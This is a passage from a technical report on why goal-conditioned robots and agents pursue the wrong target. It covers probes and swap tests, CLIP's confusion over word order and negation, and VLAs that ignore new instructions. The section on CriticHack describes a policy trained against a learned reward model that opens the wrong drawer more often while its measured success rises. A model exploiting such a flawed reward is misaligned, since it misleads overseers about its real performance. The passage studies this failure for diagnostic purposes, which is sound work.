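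Whatever the design, the average score can be misleading. Suppose the robot has ten goals, equally common in the test. The kitchen and the laboratory share a code, and the other eight goals each have their own. A perfect probe, meaning one that makes the best possible use of the codes, names the eight correctly every time and can only guess between the other two. Its average accuracy is

(8 × 100% + 2 × 50%) / 10 = 90%.

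The probe is at chance on the merged pair, even though its 90% average across the ten goals looks good. With 100 goals and one merged pair, the average would be 99%. An encoder that slightly blurs all ten goals could also score 90%, but it would cause different problems.

Reporting accuracy by goal is better but can still mislead. If the probe outputs "laboratory" whenever it receives the shared code, it scores 100% on the laboratory and 0% on the kitchen, so the laboratory appears to have a perfect code. The tester should therefore report results by pair, running the probe only on photographs of the two rooms and counting how often it scores the correct room higher. For the kitchen and the laboratory, the result is 50% however the probe breaks the tie.

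Each pair needs enough photographs to make a high score by guessing unlikely. With 20 photographs for a pair, a probe that is only guessing gets 15 or more right about one time in 50, so a merged pair could pass.

### Two ways a probe can mislead

A probe may detect a difference that is too small for the policy to use. Suppose kitchen codes cluster around 0 along one direction and laboratory codes around 0.001, with a typical spread of 0.0001 in each cluster. A probe with a threshold of 0.0005 will almost never misclassify a code. A policy with the sensitivity of 2 from the earlier example would change its action probabilities by at most 0.002 and go to the laboratory under both commands. The probe is trained to find this difference, while the policy's training may never have rewarded finding it.

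Conversely, a weak probe can miss a difference that the policy uses. For example, kitchen codes might lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and laboratory codes near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two rooms' codes, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four clusters correctly. A policy network could classify all four correctly by multiplying each code's two numbers.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests whether probes can recover the contents of each square in a grid from the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that received the grid as text and had to move to a goal square. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and a small neural network 75.7%. A tester who used only the linear probe would have badly underestimated what the model represented.

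The stronger probe still located the goal imprecisely. It labelled the goal square correctly 83–99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. The model may have represented the location only roughly, or the probe may have failed to extract a more precise representation. The model's moves offer some support for the first explanation. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the grid the probe decoded, although that grid could also have the walls or the agent's position wrong.

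Using several probes of different strengths reduces the risk that a weak probe will miss a difference between codes, but it also makes it easier to find differences that the policy cannot use. The tester has to observe the policy's behaviour to learn what it does with the codes.

### Commanded and reached goals

The most direct record of behaviour is a table with a row for each commanded goal and a column for each place the robot ended up. After 100 trips per command from the same starting points, a robot with one code for the kitchen and the laboratory might produce this:

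| Command | Kitchen | Laboratory | Storeroom | No room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 3 | 95 | 0 | 2 |
| Laboratory | 2 | 95 | 1 | 2 |
| Storeroom | 0 | 3 | 95 | 2 |

The first two rows differ only by chance. With 100 trips in each row, two rates near 95% can easily be about six points apart.

If the rows for two goals clearly differ, their codes must differ too, provided that the policy receives no other information about the goal. Matching rows are less conclusive, because the policy might be ignoring a difference between the codes, or its actions might not have affected where it ended up.

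Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a formula that separates these possibilities. Their observer watches a person with an unknown goal G and tries to infer it from the trajectory τ, the sequence of states that follows. Let B be the behaviour that the goal induces, with goals that produce the same policy counted together. From a given starting state,

H(G | τ) = H(G | B) + H(B | τ).

The left-hand side is the observer's remaining uncertainty about the goal. The first term on the right is goal-policy aliasing, where several goals produce the same behaviour. The second is policy-trajectory ambiguity, where different behaviours lead to trajectories that look the same.

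For the robot with ten equally common goals, the observer starts with log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Two of the ten goals induce the same behaviour, and telling them apart would take one bit, so goal-policy aliasing is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits. Even if the robot drives perfectly and the observer watches every trip, its behaviour can reveal at most 3.12 bits. In a more extreme example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a hundred goals induce only two behaviours, so behaviour can reveal at most one bit about the goal.

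The robot in the uncontrollable lift illustrates the second term. It might have pressed against a different wall for each landing, but the two behaviours would have looked the same in a record of only the floor where the doors opened. Better records can reduce this kind of uncertainty, but they cannot remove goal-policy aliasing, because in that case the behaviour itself does not differ.

Noise in an agent's choices can create more uncertainty about its goal than aliasing does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated random one-step choices with eight actions and five possible goals. Of the initial 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, 1.69 remained because of policy-trajectory ambiguity and 0.14 because of goal-policy aliasing.

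Goal-policy aliasing is 0.2 bits whether the encoder merged the two goals or the policy ignored the difference between their codes, so the formula cannot be used to tell which component is at fault.

Reducing the table to a single number for how well destinations predict commands is also risky. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider two goals that a person each attains 90% of the time, and then swap the outcomes. The trajectories still contain 0.9 bits of information about the goal, but the success rate falls from 90% to zero. A robot that always goes to the kitchen when told "laboratory" and to the laboratory when told "kitchen" would likewise pass an identity probe because its codes are distinct, and the table would show the fault only if it kept its labels.

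### The swap test

In a swap test, the tester places the robot at the junction, gives it the kitchen command and replaces ψ(kitchen) with ψ(laboratory) before the code reaches the policy. Everything else stays the same, including the camera image and any random numbers the policy uses. If the robot's behaviour changes, the codes differ and the policy uses the difference.

The tester can first compare the probabilities of turning left and right under the two codes, without running a trip. This also gives a lower bound on the policy's sensitivity L. If a gap of 0.001 between the codes changes the probability of a left turn by 0.3, L must be at least 300. As with comparing trips, the test only works in a state where the two goals need different actions, so swapping the codes at the charging dock would reveal nothing.

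If swapping the kitchen and laboratory codes has no effect, the tester can insert a third code, such as the code for a reception desk on the left-hand corridor. If the robot then turns left, the policy responds to codes at the junction, and the problem is specific to the first pair. If no code changes the robot's behaviour, the policy is probably ignoring its goal input. This would resemble the robot policies in which linear probes could recover the instructed target even though the robot did not pursue it.

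| Why "kitchen" leads to the laboratory | Probe on the pair | Swapping the pair's codes | Inserting the reception desk's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal codes | Chance | No change | Robot turns left |
| Codes too close for the policy | May be well above chance | Little or no change | Robot turns left |
| Conditioning neglect | May be well above chance | No change | No change |

Two controls make the result easier to trust. The first swaps the codes of two kitchen photographs, which should have no effect. The second inserts a random vector of similar length to measure how often the policy changes course just because its input is strange.

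In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used the second control on an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They first trained linear probes on the agent's internal activity to predict where it would move and where it would push each box. These probes did much better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the agent had worked out the plan and the probes were only reading it. They then added the directions the probes had found to the agent's internal activity, to make it take a longer route than usual.

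In the agent's third layer, this intervention succeeded in 98.8% of cases when the plan concerned the agent's own path and 80.6% when it concerned a box. Random vectors of similar length succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively, though the 27.8% averages five random probes whose results varied widely. Without this random-vector control, a tester could have mistaken an accidental detour for evidence that the agent had used the new plan.

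Replacing activity inside the GPT-OSS-20B agent was much less effective. The researchers took activity from a run in which the goal or the agent was in a different square and inserted it into the original run. This changed the model's choice of actions only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the model output its action. Changing one layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect.

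The two agents store information differently, which probably explains much of the contrast. The Sokoban agent has an internal grid that matches the board, and a probe that read one square's activity did almost as well as one that also read the surrounding squares. Changing the activity at a few squares is therefore enough to change the plan. In the language model, information about the goal may exist in many copies, so the others could compensate if one is changed.

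The layer at which a representation is changed can also affect how well the change steers a model. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained models without subgoal labels to predict the actions of agents that visited a series of coloured locations. In a grid world, linear probes could read the current subgoal from about the middle layer to the last. When the researchers made a small linear change to the models' activity, they steered the models towards a chosen subgoal most successfully near the middle layer.

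Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the model turns a subgoal into individual movements in its later layers. A readable trace of the subgoal may have little influence left in those layers. A failed swap in one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores its goal. An agent with a separate goal encoder is easier to test, because the tester can replace the entire code before it reaches the policy.

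Some agents use the encoder only in the critic and give the policy the raw goal. For these agents, the tester can swap the goal codes in the critic and check whether its ranking of the actions changes. This shows what the policy could learn from the critic, but the policy's behaviour needs a separate test.

### Reading a task from a network's weights

A more ambitious probe would look for a goal in a network's weights without running the network. Rajcic and Søgaard tried this with up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each trained on one of two artificial tasks. They used a second classifier to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Both linear and non-linear versions of this second classifier performed at chance.

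Rajcic and Søgaard argue that networks can implement the same goal in many ways, so a goal has no unique signature in the weights. They acknowledge that the result may instead reflect limits of the classifiers they used as probes.

Identity probing is easier than recognising "kitchen" across a thousand separately trained networks, because the probe compares codes from a single encoder, in which the kitchen's code has the same meaning on every trip. The same difficulty would arise if engineers retrained the encoder but kept the old probe, because the new encoder might place the kitchen elsewhere in the embedding space. The old probe could then report a merger that had not happened, so the engineers would need to train a new one on the new codes.

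## Instruction encoders that confuse different requests

An operator might tell the office robot to "take the parcel from the kitchen to the laboratory" or to "take the parcel from the laboratory to the kitchen". The two instructions contain the same words but require opposite trips. The robot can choose the right trip only if its text encoder, the network that turns an instruction into vectors, gives the two instructions different vectors.

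### One vector or many

A text encoder splits an instruction into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each. In pooled conditioning, the policy receives a single vector for the whole instruction. In token-sequence conditioning, it receives all the token vectors and can use them separately.

Pooling lets a robot policy borrow an encoder that already knows some language. *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020) was an early demonstration that policies perform better with pretrained sentence vectors than when they have to learn language from scratch. Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, use the text half of CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained with a contrastive loss to match images with their captions. At each step, their policy receives

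c = v ‖ q ‖ h(CLIP(ℓ)),

where v describes the camera image, q gives the positions of the robot's joints, ℓ is the instruction, h is a small learned network, and ‖ joins vectors end to end. They rescale the CLIP vector to length 1 before h reads it.

CLIP is frozen, so robot training does not change its weights. If it gives two instructions the same vector, h has the same output for both, and no number of demonstrations can teach the robot to tell them apart from that output. A policy that receives only the pooled vector and the camera image therefore can't tell which of the two instructions it was given. Qi and Yang's robot may still be able to find the target, because it also receives masks that mark selected objects in the image.

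The simplest pooling method averages the token vectors. Suppose an encoder represents "kitchen" by the number 1 and "laboratory" by 2, then adds 10 to whichever comes first and 20 to whichever comes second. "From the kitchen to the laboratory" gives 11 and 22, and the reverse trip gives 12 and 21. Both pairs average 16.5, so pooling merges the two requests even though the encoder recorded the word order.

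Exact ties like this are rare in practice because each token's vector also depends on the words around it. CLIP uses the vector of a marker at the end of the text, which can depend on every earlier token, rather than an average. But the result is still one vector of fixed size, and the policy cannot use any information the encoder leaves out of it.

A policy that receives the sequence usually reads it using attention. It gives each token a weight, which can depend on what the robot currently sees, and takes the weighted average of the token vectors. In the example, a policy that puts all its weight on the second room gets 22 for one request and 21 for the other. The two requests merge exactly only if their weighted averages are equal for every set of weights the policy uses, which is unlikely if the token vectors differ. The policy may still respond too weakly to the difference.

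Some systems have both a token sequence and a goal vector. In *PRTS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a large robot model to give each instruction a goal embedding, using a contrastive loss like that of Eysenbach and colleagues. The loss contrasts the matching instruction with instructions for other tasks in the batch. If those tasks mostly take place in visibly different scenes, the scene alone may be enough to identify the matching instruction, as the walls were in Sokoban. Even if the goal embeddings merged different instructions, the policy would still receive the difference between them, because it predicts actions from the instruction's tokens and uses the goal embeddings only to shape training.

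### Ten tasks with one instruction

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, tested what happens when every instruction has the same encoding. Their 48.9-million-parameter policy learns by imitating recorded actions. It normally receives the token sequence and its average. The average also influences which details the policy extracts from each camera image. For the test, they trained a version that had no text encoder and used one learned constant in place of the average.

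The most informative results come from LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten robot-arm tasks that share one scene and differ only in the instruction. With language, the policy succeeded on 95.8% of trials, and a classifier reading its visual features identified the task from the first frame every time. With the constant, success fell to 9.2% and task recognition to 8.6%, both close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten tasks.

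The observed success rates add up to 92% across the ten tasks, an average of 9.2%. This fits the earlier limit on merged goals, which is an average of 10% for ten goals that exclude one another. The policy behaves the same way whichever task the tester has in mind, so if the trials for different tasks start from similar arrangements, it must have completed an average of about 0.92 tasks per trial. It seems to have carried out some task competently on most trials, but usually the wrong one. Chen and colleagues also conclude that it effectively commits to a random goal, although the success rates count only the commanded task.

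Removing language did little harm elsewhere. It lowered success by at most 11.2 percentage points on the other three LIBERO sets, and raised it by about 2.7 points on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks. In these scenes, the objects on the table mostly reveal which task the robot should do. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence that a text encoder distinguishes between different requests.

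Chen and colleagues also seem to have produced a partial merger by adding a penalty that pushed all the policy's visual features towards the same random distribution. Swapping in another task's instruction normally changed these features by 49.7%, but by only 13.6% with the penalty. On LIBERO-Goal, task recognition fell to 69.6% and success to 33.0%.

The failures probably happened because the penalty removed visual detail that the policy needed to carry out the right task, not because the policy confused one task with another. In another version of the policy, which kept all the visual features instead of a selection, the classifier still recognised 99.9% of tasks with the penalty, but the policy succeeded on only 33.6% of trials.

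### Word order and attributes

Contrastively trained encoders can confuse particular pairs of requests. In Winoground, an early test that Thrush and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model has to match two images with two captions that contain the same words in different orders. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues concluded that models like CLIP often treat a caption as a bag of words, with no order or structure. Image goals have a related problem. In *Eyes Wide Shut*, Tong and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of visibly different images to which CLIP gives very similar embeddings.

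Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, showed that CLIP's caption embeddings contain information about which colour belongs to which object, but that CLIP often fails to use it when matching captions to images. They gave CLIP an image, such as one of an orange square and a blue triangle, and two captions, one correct and one with the colours swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption 50–56% of the time on three synthetic datasets, which is close to guessing. They then trained linear classifiers to predict an object's colour from the caption's embedding alone. The classifiers were right at least 99% of the time, even for combinations of colour and object that were not in their training data.

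So the text embedding did record which colour belonged to which object, but the comparison with the image embedding did not use this information. Koishigarina and colleagues found further evidence by training a single linear transformation of the text embeddings while leaving both encoders unchanged. This raised accuracy at choosing the right caption from 58% to 95% on one dataset.

A control experiment makes the classifiers' scores slightly less impressive. The researchers trained encoders to record which attributes were present but not which object had them, and linear classifiers still recovered 85% of the bindings from those encoders' text embeddings.

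The finding matters less for a policy like Qi and Yang's, which reads the text vector directly and never has to compare it with an image vector. If its demonstrations include both "put the red cube on the blue plate" and "put the blue cube on the red plate", it may learn to use the difference. The problem is more serious for a system that uses the similarity between text and image as its reward. Both arrangements score about the same, so the reward would train the robot towards either.

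An encoder can also give similar vectors to requests that need different behaviour. Measured similarities between robot instructions are hard to find, but *CRCE* (2025), a study of image generators, lists distances between CLIP's vectors for single words and short phrases. "Dog" is 0.419 from "cat" and 0.539 from "guide dog". For vectors of length 1, a distance d corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − d²/2, so these are similarities of about 0.91 and 0.85. If whole sentences followed the same pattern, a robot that matched "fetch the dog" to the closest request it knew would choose "fetch the cat" over "fetch the guide dog". The three vectors are still distinct, so a policy trained on all three requests could learn to separate them.

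*CLIP-RL* (2025) describes an agent for which distances like these would matter directly. The agent stores trained policies, each paired with an instruction. When it receives a new instruction, it compares the new embedding with the stored ones, weights each policy by similarity, and adds up the weighted parameters to get a starting policy. If "go to the kitchen" is new and its embedding is almost the same as that of "go to the laboratory", the agent starts with a large share of the laboratory policy, though later training may correct this. The distances for "dog" and "cat" do not carry over to this agent because its encoders learn from pairs of instructions and policies, not from images and captions.

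Ordinary CLIP seems poorly suited to fine distinctions between sentences. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) attributes CLIP's weak results on language-understanding tests to training that favours alignment with images over linguistic structure. *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025) used 672 machine-written examples to test whether encoders place a sentence closer to a faithful paraphrase than to a sentence about the same content with the opposite meaning. CLIP did so 64.0% of the time on average, compared with 83.9% for MiniLM and 93.5% for MPNet, which were both trained on text alone.

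An encoder that is sensitive to word order can separate descriptions with the same meaning and still confuse ones with different meanings. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that swapping the first two sentences of a long image description made retrieval worse for all four encoders tested, although the swap leaves the meaning more or less intact. The largest drop, 8.5%, was for the newer SigLIP 2.

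### Negation

"Go to any room except the laboratory" names only the room the robot should avoid. An encoder that mostly records which things a sentence mentions will give this instruction a code similar to the one for "go to the laboratory".

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called NegBench to measure this. In one task, a model chooses among four descriptions of an image. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description was affirmative, such as "this image includes a dog", but 3% of the time when it was a negation.

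Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the errors were systematic. If an image shows a dog and no cat, a model that ignores "not" will prefer the false description "this image does not include a dog" to the correct "this image does not include a cat", because the dog is visible. Alhamoud and colleagues found that larger versions of CLIP did no better on the task overall, and neither did the more recent SigLIP and AIMV2. *HANCLIP* (2026) still describes many current models as performing near chance on queries that depend on negation.

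*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the training data. Captions on the internet rarely describe what is absent, and a training batch rarely contains both a caption and its negation. This is the same problem of easy negatives that arose with the box arrangements.

As with word order, information about negation is often present but hard to use. Sammani and colleagues had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a linear classifier to tell the originals from the negated versions using the activity inside CLIP's text encoder. At the fourth layer, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time. When they shifted the encoder's activity along the direction the classifier had found, the top-ranked image was correct for 54.3% of a set of simple negated queries, up from 44.9%.

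The classifier only had to detect that a caption contained a negation, not which object the negation applied to, which is easier than telling requests apart. It also did best on the middle layers, whereas a pooled policy receives only the final output. *Not Just What's There* (2026) maps CLIP's final text features and shows each sentence close to its own negation, though apparently still separable. So ordinary CLIP seems to give a sentence and its negation nearly equal codes.

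ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on negated captions, was meant to fix negation but caused a much more complete merger. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it gives captions of the form "this image includes A but not B" the same embedding, whatever A and B are. If a robot's text encoder did this to instructions, "go to the kitchen but not the laboratory" and "go to the laboratory but not the kitchen" would have the same embedding. Such an encoder could still easily separate negated requests from affirmative ones, so it could pass the kind of test that Sammani and colleagues ran with their classifier.

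### Looking for an agent that went wrong

No published study appears to show an agent reaching the wrong target because its instruction encoder gave two requests the same code. The tests of CLIP measure how it ranks captions and images, so applying their results to robots is an inference. Three experiments come fairly close to showing such a failure in an agent.

The first involves image generators, many of which use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that replacing this encoder with a version trained on negation made the generators better at leaving out what the prompt excluded. Only the encoder changed, so this is good evidence that it caused some of the errors. However, image generators don't travel or act over time, unlike the agents in this report.

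*Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how robots handle negated instructions. Its benchmark, NegaBench, has ten simulated scenarios with requests such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". π0.5, which had learned the necessary skills from affirmative instructions, succeeded on 2.60% of the negated ones. A robot choosing at random among chips, a hamburger and fries would pick an acceptable food two times in three. The much lower success rate suggests that the robot usually went for the excluded object, although trials that failed for other reasons also lower it.

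The researchers then inserted small layers that revise the instruction's token vectors when the instruction contains a negation. They trained these layers to bring the revised instruction and the visual features it influences closer to those for an acceptable affirmative request, such as placing the hamburger. They kept the original model frozen, including the part that produces movements. The success rate rose to 88.45% in simulation, and from 12.4% to 88.8% on a real robot.

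This is strong evidence that the robot had the skills and that its representation of the request was at fault, but it is weaker evidence of aliasing. Each inserted layer contains a gate that detects negation from the token vectors. The gate could work only if the frozen model's vectors already differed between negated and affirmative requests. The rest of the model apparently failed to turn that difference into the right action, which is closer to the conditioning neglect in *Encoded but Not in Control*. Li and colleagues also trained the layers on a given set of negated instructions, so the results do not show that the robot would understand new kinds of exclusion.

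In the third experiment, the confusion is in the reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of several. The policy had only this task and received no instruction. A separate model, Robometer, took the instruction and frames from each attempt as input and estimated whether the attempt had succeeded. This estimate was the reward.

Before training, the policy opened the correct drawer on 17.2% of trials and the wrong one on 14.1%. Training against Robometer raised correct openings by 10.2 percentage points and wrong ones by 10.9. Training with the simulator's own record of success as the reward raised correct openings by 13.9 points and wrong ones by 1.6 points, the latter within the margin of error. On a real robot, the policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer on 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3%.

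Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts that achieved very little. When the failure was an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, the success scored higher only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises large departures from the original policy. The ideal new policy gives each attempt τ a probability

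p_new(τ) ∝ p_old(τ) exp(r(τ)/β),

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose this factor is 2 for an attempt that opens either drawer and 1 for every other attempt. The original shares of 17.2%, 14.1% and 68.7% then become about 26%, 21% and 52%. Success rises, so someone who watches only the success rate will think that training is going well, while the wrong drawer becomes more common at almost the same rate.

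This resembles the earlier case in which a critic gives two goals the same score and trains the policy on those scores. The low score for telling the drawers apart might arise because Robometer encodes "middle drawer" and "upper drawer" too similarly, or because it distinguishes the phrases but misjudges which drawer opened in the video. Scoring the same video under both instructions would show whether Robometer fails to use the words or is generally weak at judging drawers.

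### Language-model agents

A language-model agent receives its request as text, along with any earlier conversation and the results of its actions. Every layer computes a new vector for every token, so a tester has no single goal code to compare or swap, as the earlier experiment on GPT-OSS-20B illustrated.

The equal-code argument still holds if everything that influences the agent's next output is the same under two requests. But differently worded requests start as different tokens, and the agent can draw on those tokens as long as the text stays in its context. The requests would merge completely only if the difference disappeared from everything the later computations use. A more realistic danger is that the difference survives but has too little influence on what the agent does.

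Exact mergers become possible again if one part of the system rewrites the request for another part. In one of the systems that Li and colleagues used for comparison, a small vision-language model looks at the scene, rewrites a negated instruction as an affirmative one and passes it to the robot policy. If it turned both "give me the knife" and "give me any tool except the knife" into "pick up the knife", the policy would receive identical inputs, and the equal-code argument would apply. The same could happen if an agent left out a "not" when summarising a long conversation or delegating part of a task to another agent. Agents that choose tools or stored notes by comparing embeddings also rely on one vector per request at that step.

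The argument about confidence also applies here. An agent that checks its finished work against a faulty summary of the request will conclude that it succeeded. Checking the work against the original wording could catch the error.

There is little direct evidence that instruction encoders merge different requests. Li and colleagues cite studies in which language models did worse on negated prompts, and in some cases larger models did worse than smaller ones. They also cite work on models' internal activity that found shortcuts interfering with how the models process negated meanings. These studies show that a model can misread a request, but a wrong answer doesn't establish that the model merged the request with another, or show what an agent would do over a long task. A tester could fill in the table of commanded and reached goals without access to the model's internals, by giving an agent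 both versions of the parcel instruction from the same starting point and recording where each parcel ends up.

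## Robots that encode the right target and pursue another

A robot can also behave the same way under two instructions that its encoder represents differently, usually because its policy acts on the scene rather than the instruction. This failure, called conditioning neglect, looks just like goal aliasing to the operator, because in both cases the robot skilfully fetches the wrong object.

Most of the evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), such as π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, which are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, in which a given scene often comes with a single task. If an arrangement of groceries appears only in recordings where the robot picks up the ketchup, the model can imitate those recordings without using the instruction.

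*LangForce* (2026) describes a VLA that never received instructions. It succeeded on 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that did receive them. As in most of Chen and colleagues' tests without language, the task was mostly clear from the scene.

### New requests in familiar scenes

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF to test whether policies follow instructions that the scene does not suggest. They kept the scenes of the LIBERO benchmark and wrote new instructions that were possible in each scene but rare or absent there during training. Each trial in the four suites gets separate scores for the instructed task and for the familiar task, which the policy learned in that scene. The table gives the results for π0.5.

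| Suite | Tasks | What the new instruction requires | Instructed task completed | Familiar task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 15 | An object that was only background in training | 24.4% | 56.9% |
| CF-Object | 10 | A different object | 5.8% | 66.8% |
| CF-Long | 10 | Several steps involving new targets | 15.8% | 50.4% |
| CF-OOD | 15 | An object absent from the LIBERO training data | 6.9% | 69.6% |
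| Average of the suites | | | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0.5 completed the familiar tasks, which it had not been told to do, more than four times as often as the instructed ones. OpenVLA-OFT did worse, succeeding 0.4% of the time on the instructed tasks and 78.6% on the familiar ones.

Fang and colleagues also recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, which they call grounding. π0.5 touched it in 30.8% of trials, often without completing the task, so poor execution explains part of its low score. But poor motor control alone would not explain why it touched the familiar object in 65.6% of trials.

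The same policy completed 51.7% of the ordinary LIBERO tasks with no instruction. The exception was LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene. There the policy completed 10.2%, about the same as Chen and colleagues' policy without language.

### Signs that the instruction has an effect

Three results from Fang and colleagues suggest that the robot has some information about the new target, which it would lack if the encoder had merged each new request with the familiar one.

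In 50 trials per instruction, π0.5's grasps clustered tightly around the familiar object when it was given the familiar instruction, and still centred on that object when it was given no instruction. With a new instruction, some grasps moved to the newly requested object, so the new instruction had an effect that an empty one did not.

They also removed the familiar object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the new instructions. π0.5 then completed the instructed task 54.4% of the time, up from 24.4%, and the average across three policies rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. This fits neglect well, since the robot could find the requested object once the object that attracted it more was gone. However, a robot that picked at random would also do better with fewer objects to choose from. Running the reduced scenes with an empty instruction would show how much of the gain comes from having fewer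 objects.

Fang and colleagues describe the problem with Bayes' rule. For an action a, an observation o and an instruction l,

P(a|o,l) ∝ P(a|o) · P(l|a,o).

The policy weights each action by how habitual it is in this scene, multiplied by how well it fits the instruction. Suppose the office robot habitually turns right at the junction, towards the laboratory, 99% of the time. The operator says "kitchen", which fits a left turn 20 times better than a right turn. The weights are then 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 for left and 0.99 for right, so the robot still turns right 83% of the time. If the encoder had merged the two commands, both turns would fit the instruction equally well, and the robot would turn right 99% of the time. Because the robot usually turns right in both cases, an observer could easily mistake one case for the other.

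Their remedy, counterfactual action guidance, strengthens the second factor without retraining the policy. It computes one action with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a_CAG = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

Setting ω = 1 gives the original policy's action. Fang and colleagues used ω = 1.5 for π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. If the robot would steer 40 degrees to the right without an instruction and 10 degrees to the right when told "kitchen", ω = 1.5 makes it steer 5 degrees to the left (40 − 1.5 × 30 = −5).

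The action without an instruction can come from the same policy with the text left out, or from a second policy trained on images alone. Using the same policy raised π0.5's success on instructed tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, and using the second policy raised it to 21.7%. Contact with the requested object rose from 30.8% to 40.5% with the same policy and to 46.3% with the second.

Guidance cannot separate two requests with the same code, because a_with would be the same for both. The gains therefore suggest that many of the new requests were still distinct when they reached the policy's output. They aren't conclusive, because guidance also pushes the robot away from its habit, which might lead it to the right object by chance. With the second option, completion of the familiar task fell by 24.7 percentage points and completion of the instructed task rose by 8.5, so the robot often stopped completing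 the familiar task without completing the instructed one instead. Fang and colleagues also found that too much guidance makes the movements less accurate.

The researchers trained π0.5 on a real robot arm, using 20 demonstrations of a familiar task and at most one of each alternative. In one scene with three identical white cups, the familiar task was to pick up the middle one. When told to take the left cup, the robot went for the middle one in eight of ten trials. In another scene, it had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to move only the apple, it often moved the banana too. Guidance raised the success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points across the scenes in the main real-robot tests.

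### Probing for the instructed target

*Encoded but Not in Control* runs this kind of test and also examines the representation directly. It covers two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future video as well as actions. The researchers used LIBERO-Object, a set of ten scenes with several groceries in each. They replaced the name of the usual target with that of another object in view and left the scene unchanged.

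| Policy | Went for the new target | Went for the original target | Completed the new task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |

The two VLAs did much the same in six real scenes, where they went for the original target in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

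An encoder that merged all the object names could produce the same table. The policy would use the scene to fill in the missing name, as the robot in the earlier example used the time of day to choose a room. To check for this, the researchers trained linear probes on the VLAs' internal activity to predict which object the instruction named. They averaged the activity over the instruction's tokens to get one vector for each combination of scene and target, with 60 combinations in LIBERO-Object and 36 in the real scenes. On held-out combinations, the probes identified the target with essentially perfect accuracy, both before and after the models were trained on robot demonstrations. They also identified the scene almost perfectly.

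This rules out a complete merger of the object names in the probed vectors. The result is unsurprising because all the instructions followed one template and differed only in the object's name. The probe would have failed only if the network had erased the difference between "milk" and "ketchup" from the tokens for those words. The paper describes no control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed, but such a control matters less for an identity probe than for a distance probe.

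The policies also responded to language. When a random sentence replaced the whole instruction, π0.5's success on the original LIBERO-Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. On LIBERO-Goal it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%, close to what guessing among ten tasks would give. The researchers also decoded a predicted action from every layer of each network and found that naming another visible object changed these predictions, though the changed predictions may still not move the arm towards that object.

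In π0.5, instruction tokens supplied 25.6–27.9% of the attention-based input to the action-generating part of the network on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0 and 9.7% in the real scenes. The rest came from the images and the robot's own state. Even a small share could be enough to specify the target, because choosing among six objects takes less than three bits of information. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the gripper still went to it.

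Training on robot demonstrations also changed how the instruction vectors were organised. The researchers split these vectors into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation was explained only by the scene and how much only by the target. From the second layer onwards, the scene's share grew and the target's share shrank in every component. The researchers do not claim that this causes the neglect, but it shows how a probe's accuracy can stay near 100% while the information it reads becomes a smaller part of the representation.

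An identity probe on the instruction would therefore pass both VLAs, even though they fetch the wrong object most of the time.

### Knowing the name and finding the object

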